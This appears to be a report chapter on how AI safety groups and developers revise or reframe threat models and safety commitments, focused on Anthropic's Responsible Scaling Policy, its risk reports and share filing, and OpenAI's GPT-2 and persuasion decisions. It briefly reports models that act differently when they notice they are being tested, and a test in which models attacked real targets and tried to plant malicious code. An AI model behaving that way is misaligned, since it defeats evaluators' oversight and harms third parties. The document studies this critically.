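The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has changed course more often than most AI safety groups. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave a history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*:

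| Period | Main work | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| From 2000 | Bringing about superintelligence quickly | |
| From about 2003 | Making superintelligence safe | The threat model |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with catastrophic risk | The means |
| From 2013 | Mathematical theory of how intelligent agents behave | The means |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with more engineering | The means |
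| From 2023 | Policy and public communication | The means |

MIRI revised its threat model only when it turned to safety, and Bourgon says Yudkowsky's original view was "completely wrong". MIRI's later changes were to its plans for dealing with the danger, and it was candid about those too. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. Its main policy aim then became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

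The main reasons, according to Bourgon, were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. The update also includes one dissenting view, that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that the more important gap was a lack of stronger technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies.

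MIRI treated its failed research mainly as a sign that the problem was extremely hard. But the research might also have failed because MIRI chose a poor approach, or because its theories described a kind of AI that nobody was building. The last explanation would weaken the threat model as well as the research. An institute that has lost faith in its methods but not in its threat model should explain why it rejects that possibility, because the failure alone doesn't rule it out.

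Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, so it could change direction without first asking donors to agree. When it held one in December 2025, MIRI (2025) sought $4.4 million from donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds, and admitted that it didn't know how many past supporters would pay for communications and governance work. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching funds, for a total of roughly $3.4 million of the $6 million target. The shortfall may mean that donors preferred the research, but MIRI was also out of practice at fundraising and still had $10 million in reserve. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a new anonymous donor in 2026 who gave at least $500,000.

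### METR, Apollo and the tripwire

People disagree about how far the evaluators METR and Apollo Research have moved since 2023 away from tests that work as tripwires. That year METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, which evaluators' tests would trigger. Apollo Research, founded the same year, tests whether AI systems deceive the people who make and use them.

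The case that METR and Apollo changed direction substantially rests on the work they became known for. In 2025 METR measured how long a coding task AI could complete and whether AI tools sped up programmers, and neither result obliged a company to do anything. Apollo worked with OpenAI that year on training models not to scheme, which is closer to fixing a model than to warning about it. Other work suggests a smaller change. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR assessed whether the model could automate AI research, sabotage its developers or survive outside human control, partly by using its measurements of task length. METR has also reviewed companies' risk reports and now has staff working inside Anthropic.

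On either account, the threat models remained believable, but it became harder to assume that a test would show clearly when an AI model had become dangerous. In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would have revealed little. This was an unusually open admission for an organization that mainly produces tests. How much the change matters depends on how often outside tests had made companies delay a release or add a safeguard. If they hardly ever had, the evaluators gave up a promising idea without losing much actual protection.

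### When alarm rewards a claim of vindication

D.A.R.E. had to explain bad results to a sceptical public. By late 2026, groups that warned about AI were instead tempted to treat events as confirmation of their warnings. MIRI announced on its updates page that "the global conversation on AI has begun", citing the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. In another post, MIRI said it had been warning of extinction for over two decades, which is accurate if the count starts in about 2003, when it turned to safety.

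Some of the three developments are better evidence than others. The incidents bear most directly on how AI systems behave, although Kapoor and Narayanan can explain them too. Employees know things that outsiders don't, but some may have formed their views by reading MIRI's arguments, in which case their agreement adds less than it seems. Public alarm is the weakest evidence, because MIRI has spent years trying to create it. Its growth shows that the campaign is working or that the news is frightening, and either could be true whether or not superintelligence would kill everyone.

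Claims of vindication can also hide errors. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast for human-level AI was about 2032. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably replace the best human researchers in 2027, MIRI's staff may have underestimated the pace of progress. That error would make MIRI's warning look more urgent, so supporters would have little reason to mention it. A group that made ten predictions but advertises only the three that came true will also appear to have a perfect record.

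Donors can ask such a group for the predictions it made before the incidents, including those that failed. They can also ask whether it had described this kind of event or only expressed a general feeling that something would go wrong. The group probably won't volunteer the answers. Tetlock's experts seldom considered whether their successful predictions were due to luck, and a group that is raising money has even less reason to.

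## How AI companies' safety commitments affect what they admit

A campaign group can choose which of its old predictions to mention. AI developers that have published if-then commitments have less freedom, at least on paper, because anyone can check whether they did what they promised. But a company usually runs the tests itself and bears the burden of any response the results trigger, so the more it has promised to do about a dangerous model, the more it has to lose by finding one.

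### What a costly promise does to a test

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company weighs the harm from an unprotected dangerous model at 100 units, and that the response it has promised would prevent all of that harm. Declaring that a model has crossed the threshold is then worthwhile when

chance that the model has crossed × 100 > cost of the promised response

A company that has promised a filter costing 5 units should declare the threshold crossed if the chance that the model has crossed it is above 5 percent, while one that has promised a pause costing 60 units should wait until the chance is above 60 percent. If the evidence points to a 30 percent chance, a company will therefore declare the threshold crossed if it promised a filter, but report that the model is still below the threshold if it promised a pause. As a result, outsiders learn less about a danger when the response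 it calls for is more drastic.

This can happen without anyone lying, because staff decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how to interpret a borderline score. If it were clear when a model had crossed a capability threshold, a company would have to falsify the result, but Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had found these thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

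Anthropic's record fits the part of this example in which protections are inexpensive. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, called ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"), although it couldn't establish that its new model was dangerous enough to need them. It later described their cost as reasonable.

A commitment can also make it easier for a company to respond, because the company has to prepare. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters, and Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on carrying out the policy, believes it would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick. A promise helps most when the company can keep it, but only with effort. If the company can't keep it, the promise mainly gives it a reason to avoid making the finding that would trigger it.

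### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a frontier safety framework. In it, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It has revised the policy eight times since.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
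| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader escape clause; self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for automating AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause promise and cyber operations dropped; regular risk reports and public safety goals added |
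| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined again |

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor reached one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

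In one of the 2024 changes, Anthropic openly admitted that it had overstated a threat. It had planned stronger safeguards for any model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the danger, but later concluded that these abilities, at the level it had set, did not warrant such safeguards. This counts as a revision because Anthropic named the old claim, judged it mistaken and changed what it would do. The admission also spared Anthropic an expense, so it is weaker evidence of candour than an admission that created one.

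Anthropic also disclosed small failures to follow its own rules. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. One of its remedies was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed work, which is plausible, but companies often decide that a rule they struggle to follow was too strict. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Eight days before Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 security standard was in force, it stopped requiring that security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Even if that is right, the timing made it look as though Anthropic had weakened the standard so that it could meet it.

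### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy with an assessment of how the policy had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and governments had begun to require them. Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would act in response to a model crossing a threshold. This had mostly not happened, because the evidence on biological risk was too ambiguous to convince them and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. The safeguards that later models were expected to need might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

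Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a fuller defence, speaking for himself. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required protections in that time without pausing, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought the rules were damaging the company's risk assessments, because staff would face constant pressure to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its protections were good enough. He also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone. He expected it to make the company look deluded and to encourage rivals, some of which would see an opportunity.

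His account is good evidence that the incentive was real, since he saw how the policy worked in practice and was criticizing his own employer's rules. He is also married to Anthropic's president and so has a stake in the company's success, which is a reason for caution about the remedy he chose. If Anthropic can go ahead because less careful companies would otherwise take the lead, those companies can make the same argument about Anthropic.

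The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Every three to six months, it will publish a risk report covering its public models and its most capable unreleased ones. It will also publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and publicly grade its progress on them. Security against state hackers is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Companies seldom have clear evidence about their competitors' unreleased models, so this promise may never apply.

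### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's earlier policy was a binding commitment, mainly because of how its employees used to describe it. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions "are very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said he meant that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast.

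Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows it to cross a threshold before its competitors do, as Mowshowitz observes. The earlier escape clause applied when a competitor was about to cross one without proper safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little to a danger somebody else was already creating. The clause is therefore a weaker defence of the change than it looks, although Anthropic's defenders can point out that the clause made the original promise conditional and that Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy.

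Some critics don't want the old promise back. Habryka called the original policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for making the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for withdrawing the promise before it had to break it. He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and stop, which it believed would let others take the lead. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that any extra risk from its models was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They welcomed the risk reports but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its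 own progress. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

By the four questions for telling revision from reframing, Anthropic revised its theory of how the policy would work but reframed its commitment to pause, the one most people had noticed. It named the old theory, said which parts had failed and changed the policy. It was less direct about the pause. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in version 3.0, yet the word "pause" does not appear in the company's announcement. The policy's introduction says that the approach has changed, but presents the old commitment as one to reduce risk "to acceptable levels". Few readers in 2023 would have thought a promise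 to pause meant a set of public goals.

### The missing cyber threshold

Version 3.0 also dropped cyber operations. Anthropic had never given them their own threshold, but it had listed them as a capability it was actively assessing. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may have come to doubt that hacking could cause a catastrophe.

This omission became awkward over the next few months. Pre-release tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed a large advance in offensive hacking, and the company kept the model from general release. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with the models' usual safeguards off and internet access on. Models acted against real targets in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 separate actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source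 project. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that suspected state-sponsored groups were among those that had used Claude in hacking operations over the previous six months.

These events affected how Anthropic assessed its other risks. In its August 2026 risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the institute's test. It thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". A security blogger who read all 186 pages wrote in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company's report had no chapter, rating or threshold for hacking, although hacking accounted for more of the changes than anything else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the exclusion of hacking "odd, even now".

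Later versions of Anthropic's policy did not restore cyber operations. Version 3.4 has thresholds for basic chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no newer policy on Anthropic's website in mid-November.

There is a reasonable case for leaving hacking out. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and most cyberattacks fall far short of that. Even without a threshold, the company held back Mythos 5 and put stronger filters on Fable 5, a version of the same model for general use. But in June 2026 Anthropic proposed legal duties that made offensive cyber operations one of their priorities. It is hard to see why the company would leave a danger it considers serious enough for a law off its own list.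 Without a threshold or a rating, Anthropic has made no claim about cyber risk that later events could show to be wrong.

The risk reports have worked better for biology. Under the new policy, Anthropic must report where its safeguards departed from what it described in the previous report. In August it disclosed the eleven months of contractor chats without bioweapon filters and, as The Next Web reported, downgraded its February verdict on its safety. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic searched the surviving transcripts and, excluding those produced by its own testers, found 62 that needed a closer look. It saw no sign of worrying misuse in them. The new reporting rule probably helped bring about this open admission that Anthropic's earlier assessment had been too favourable.

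### The threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had more trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research than any other. The worry is that AI systems could speed up their own development until nobody can assess the risks in time. In 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

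On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower threshold. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the lower threshold. The timing would be consistent with an attempt to avoid an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic had been working on the new policy for some time and had already published much of what the finding would have required.

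The remaining threshold was AI that could "compress" two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that this meant twice as much progress in AI's abilities, not twice as much work from each researcher. AI progress compounds, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If computing power and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold.

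Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, added further conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. If progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at its usual pace, the threshold is not met, however much the company relies on its models. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at a steady pace. The threshold can also be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

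These changes may well have improved the definition. Mowshowitz found the new wording fine, though harder to parse. But Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of July 15, one week after the definition changed, and a test is less convincing when the company being tested adjusts it just beforehand. Mowshowitz now expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

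The condition about automation is also hard for outsiders to check. When its Mythos Preview model turned out much stronger than expected, Anthropic said that interviews with the people involved made it confident that human research explained the gains it could identify. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's concession that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

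### What Anthropic said in August

The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which the evaluator METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

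METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR believed the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

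The public sentence was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. Suppose the estimate's error had a standard deviation of 0.3, a number invented for illustration. The chance that the true figure was above two would then be about 46 percent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower that chance, but "not yet" suggests to most readers that the question is settled.

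This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument. The pause promise had been gone for almost six months, so Anthropic no longer faced a ruinous penalty for saying that it might have crossed the threshold, yet it still told the public less than it told METR. Anthropic may have had other reasons. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. That aim may explain why Anthropic withheld detailed figures, but not why it left the word "plausible" out of the public version.

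### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic changed its position in November, in the documents for its public share offering. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. By then it also said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It gave as its reasons the abilities it expected future models to have and how fast its work was advancing overall, not its observations of current models.

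Outsiders had been reaching similar conclusions. METR published its assessment on November 5, and the next day Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra was giving a personal view and had not seen the confidential evidence. In a technical document dated November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is consistent with the November 10 filing, which was about where the company's research was heading.

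Relying on expectations makes sense for this danger because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old. The July policy had also said "observe or expect", so Anthropic did not invent the standard for this occasion. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. If progress turns out slower than Anthropic expected, outsiders will not be able to tell how wrong it was.

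By the four questions, this was nearly a revision. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past, but it did so in a warning to investors that didn't mention the August report, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", so it had not yet changed its actions. The threshold calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic checks on how Claude behaves, and better methods for finding weaknesses in its filters. Anthropic was already working on these, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* had marked the filter work complete in October, almost three months early.

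Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding of dramatic acceleration would have required the protection against state hackers that Karnofsky thought unachievable without something like a pause. Under the new policy, it required little that Anthropic had not already planned. Anthropic made the finding in November, as Karnofsky's argument predicts, but it had not done so in August, when the finding would have required just as little. By November, METR had published a different reading of the evidence, and American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a share offering. The change between August and November suggests that outside scrutiny and legal risk mattered at least as much as the lighter requirements, although the evidence of acceleration had also become stronger.

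### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-2

OpenAI has also had to explain a precaution that later looked excessive. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No surge of machine-written propaganda followed, so OpenAI had probably overstated the danger from GPT-2, though not necessarily from its successors.

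In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI said it used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a single sudden leap. In that case, it said, the only way to prepare would be to practise on weaker systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought the best way to make each one safe was to learn from how people used the previous one.

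Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release before leaving OpenAI, objected that this rewrote history. The company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, which was the same gradual approach it now claimed to have discovered. He said none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that OpenAI was preparing to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act.

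Brundage is largely right about the reasons OpenAI gave at the time, which were about misuse. But OpenAI also called its decision an experiment and said the field would eventually need norms about what to publish, so it was partly practising for later systems. Its 2025 account passes the first three of the four questions, since OpenAI named its old view, rejected it and had changed how it released models. The account is weaker in how it describes the old view, because a company that explains a past precaution by a theory it has since abandoned makes the precaution look more foolish than it was and the next one easier to dismiss.

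### Persuasion and the 2024 elections

A month later, in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework, so findings about persuasion could no longer block a release under it. This was a reframing of scope under the four questions. The incentive problem may have contributed. OpenAI had promised in the original framework not to release a model rated "high" in any tracked category unless safeguards lowered the rating. In 2024 and early 2025 it rated several models "medium" for persuasion, one step below that limit. In February 2025 it withheld the model behind its "deep research" tool from its service for software developers while it reconsidered how to measure persuasion.

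OpenAI also had a principled reason for the change. Its revised framework covers only harms that are severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible. Severe harms include thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda rarely meets these criteria. Recent events seemed to support the change too. In January 2024, with dozens of countries about to vote, the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Some of the feared incidents did happen. For example, a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell thousands of New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

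AI seems to have had little effect on the 2024 elections overall. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major votes, although Meta had an interest in reporting a small problem, and fact-checkers see public posts, not private conversations. The sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Precautions may also have helped, since OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the election. But anyone it refused could use another image generator, so the refusals can't explain much of why AI had so little effect.

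Later experiments instead tested whether people change their minds after talking to a chatbot. The study of more than 76,000 people by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators found that special training made chatbots up to 51 percent more persuasive, and that the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two presidential candidates in 2024. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect earlier studies found for video advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

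These results don't contradict the evidence from 2024, because they leave out the hardest part of a real campaign, which is finding voters who will talk to a party's chatbot. The researchers paid people to have the conversation. If, to use invented figures, 2 percent of voters had such a conversation and it changed the vote of one in 25 of them, it would switch 0.08 percent of votes, enough to matter only in a very close election. If 30 percent of voters were talking about politics with an assistant that someone had trained to favour one side, the same effect would switch 1.2 percent.

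The early warnings may therefore have misplaced the threat more than overstated it. Most warnings before 2024 were about fake images and recordings, which turned out to add little to older kinds of deception, while the stronger evidence now concerns conversation. OpenAI, which runs the most widely used chatbot, stopped rating its models for persuasion under its main safety policy shortly before either study came out, so it did not ignore their findings. But it would have learned more by continuing to publish the ratings, even if it had decided that a high rating should no longer stop a release.

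## What this research predicts for each kind of AI safety body

OpenAI stopped rating its models for persuasion without facing a legislature or an election, which is one reason to be careful about applying research on ministers and regulators to AI companies. Leaders work to avoid blame only if they fear it, so their response depends partly on who can notice their mistakes and who can punish them.

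### Who can punish whom

Voters can do little to an AI developer directly. Its customers can leave, but they mostly notice a wrong threat model when it gets in their way, for example when a filter blocks a legitimate biologist. They seldom learn that the developer has underestimated a danger until something goes wrong. Insurers often discipline companies by charging more for risky conduct, but Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover an AI catastrophe.

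Investors pay closer attention, but at Anthropic they can't easily replace anyone. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the board. According to Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year.

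Shareholders can still sell their shares. Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably survive one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, though he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. More likely, the company would miss a growth target and its share price would fall, which would hurt any employees who own shares.

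Founder control also removes a common way of admitting an error, which is for new leaders to disown their predecessors' claims, as Labour ministers did over mad cow disease. But founders who expect to stay are more likely than a minister who will soon move on to still be in charge when somebody exposes a reframing. Under the earlier model, this gives them more reason to revise their claims openly.

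Politicians can punish a developer for its warnings about AI as well as for its failures. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company has told investors its views on AI safety could also lead to investigations and selective enforcement. If Anthropic admitted that it had overstated a threat, officials who think it alarmist could use the admission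 against it, so it may prefer to relax the corresponding safeguard quietly.

Government institutes answer to ministers and legislators, so the research on agencies should apply best to them. Evaluators can lose access to developers' models if they publish a harsh report, or the respect of other researchers if they publish a soft one. Advocacy groups answer mainly to their donors, and sceptical critics answer mainly to their readers and fellow experts. Tetlock's research on forecasters is a better guide to advocates and critics than the research on agencies.

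People who work with an AI company can still criticize it publicly. In September 2026 Alan Chan, of the research organization GovAI, published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The next day he told reporters, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). But a policy researcher can do much of his work without the access that an evaluator needs.

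### What changes when a developer sells shares

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, its statements about danger began to reach readers who could sue over them. American law also limits what a company may say around a share offering, because publicity can count as illegal advertising of the shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it used a rule that permits only a few basic facts. Companies can still publish ordinary factual information, so this rule does little to justify silence about safety, though cautious lawyers could cite it when recommending silence.

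The registration statement carries more legal risk. If it contains an important falsehood, or is misleading because it leaves something out, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they can show they checked the statement with reasonable care.

This probably explains some of the rewording in Anthropic's filings, which changed a warning that it might overlook an acceleration into an admission that it had. American courts have allowed investors to sue over warnings that describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 an appeals court let such a claim proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a security flaw in its Google+ social network. Zinner also noticed that Anthropic's November 10 version dropped the sentence "We have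 not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The sentence may still have been true, because Anthropic based its new finding on future models, but it could have misled people who read it alongside that finding. The Securities and Exchange Commission usually publishes its correspondence about an offering some weeks afterwards, so outsiders may learn whether its staff asked for these changes.

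The law encourages companies to warn rather than reassure, because shareholders who lose money may sue a company for hiding a danger but hardly ever for exaggerating one. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a possible decline in Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned its models are. Lawyers can easily add such a warning, but deleting one is harder because the deletion would help anyone suing the company if the harm later happened.

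More warnings don't necessarily give investors more information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, which is much more informative than a warning that AI "could" pose an existential risk. The filing contains 94 pages of risks, but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. A reader could therefore come away less worried than the people who run the company.

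Securities law may discourage companies from rating a danger. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that, under a central anti-fraud rule, investors can sue a company over what it leaves out only if the omission makes something it did say misleading. A developer that rates its hacking risk as "low" therefore gives investors a statement to challenge, which it could avoid by publishing no rating, unless another rule requires disclosure. This gives Anthropic a legal reason not to restore hacking to its safety policy.

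Anthropic should find it easier to publish forecasts with dates attached now that it is a listed company. US law protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but it doesn't protect forecasts made for a first public offering. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to keep such forecasts out of the November filing, and will have less reason to keep them out of its annual reports. Its concern about helping competitors would still apply.

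### What departing staff expose

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who saw the hazards carried on for fear that a competitor would move faster.

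Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Almost seven weeks later, Anthropic told investors that there was concern about existential risk "within our organization". Its lawyers might have included this even if Hubinger had not posted, but leaving it out after his post would have been reckless.

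David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and challenged the way the company tries to make its models safe. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so his criticism was hard to dismiss as uninformed. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's approach of learning from each release "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing along with the systems' abilities, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures.

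Both men mainly offered judgments, but staff can also expose facts, and exposure becomes more likely as more people know them. Suppose 50 employees know that a threat model is wrong, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of saying so publicly in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 64 percent, compared with about 6 percent if only three people know. In the cost model's first example, reframing was worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure was below 40 percent, so a company could make reframing worthwhile by telling fewer people.

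Fear also makes it less likely that anyone will speak. If each of the 50 has only a 0.5 percent chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does falls to about 22 percent. By early October, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made some remaining colleagues more careful about what they said.

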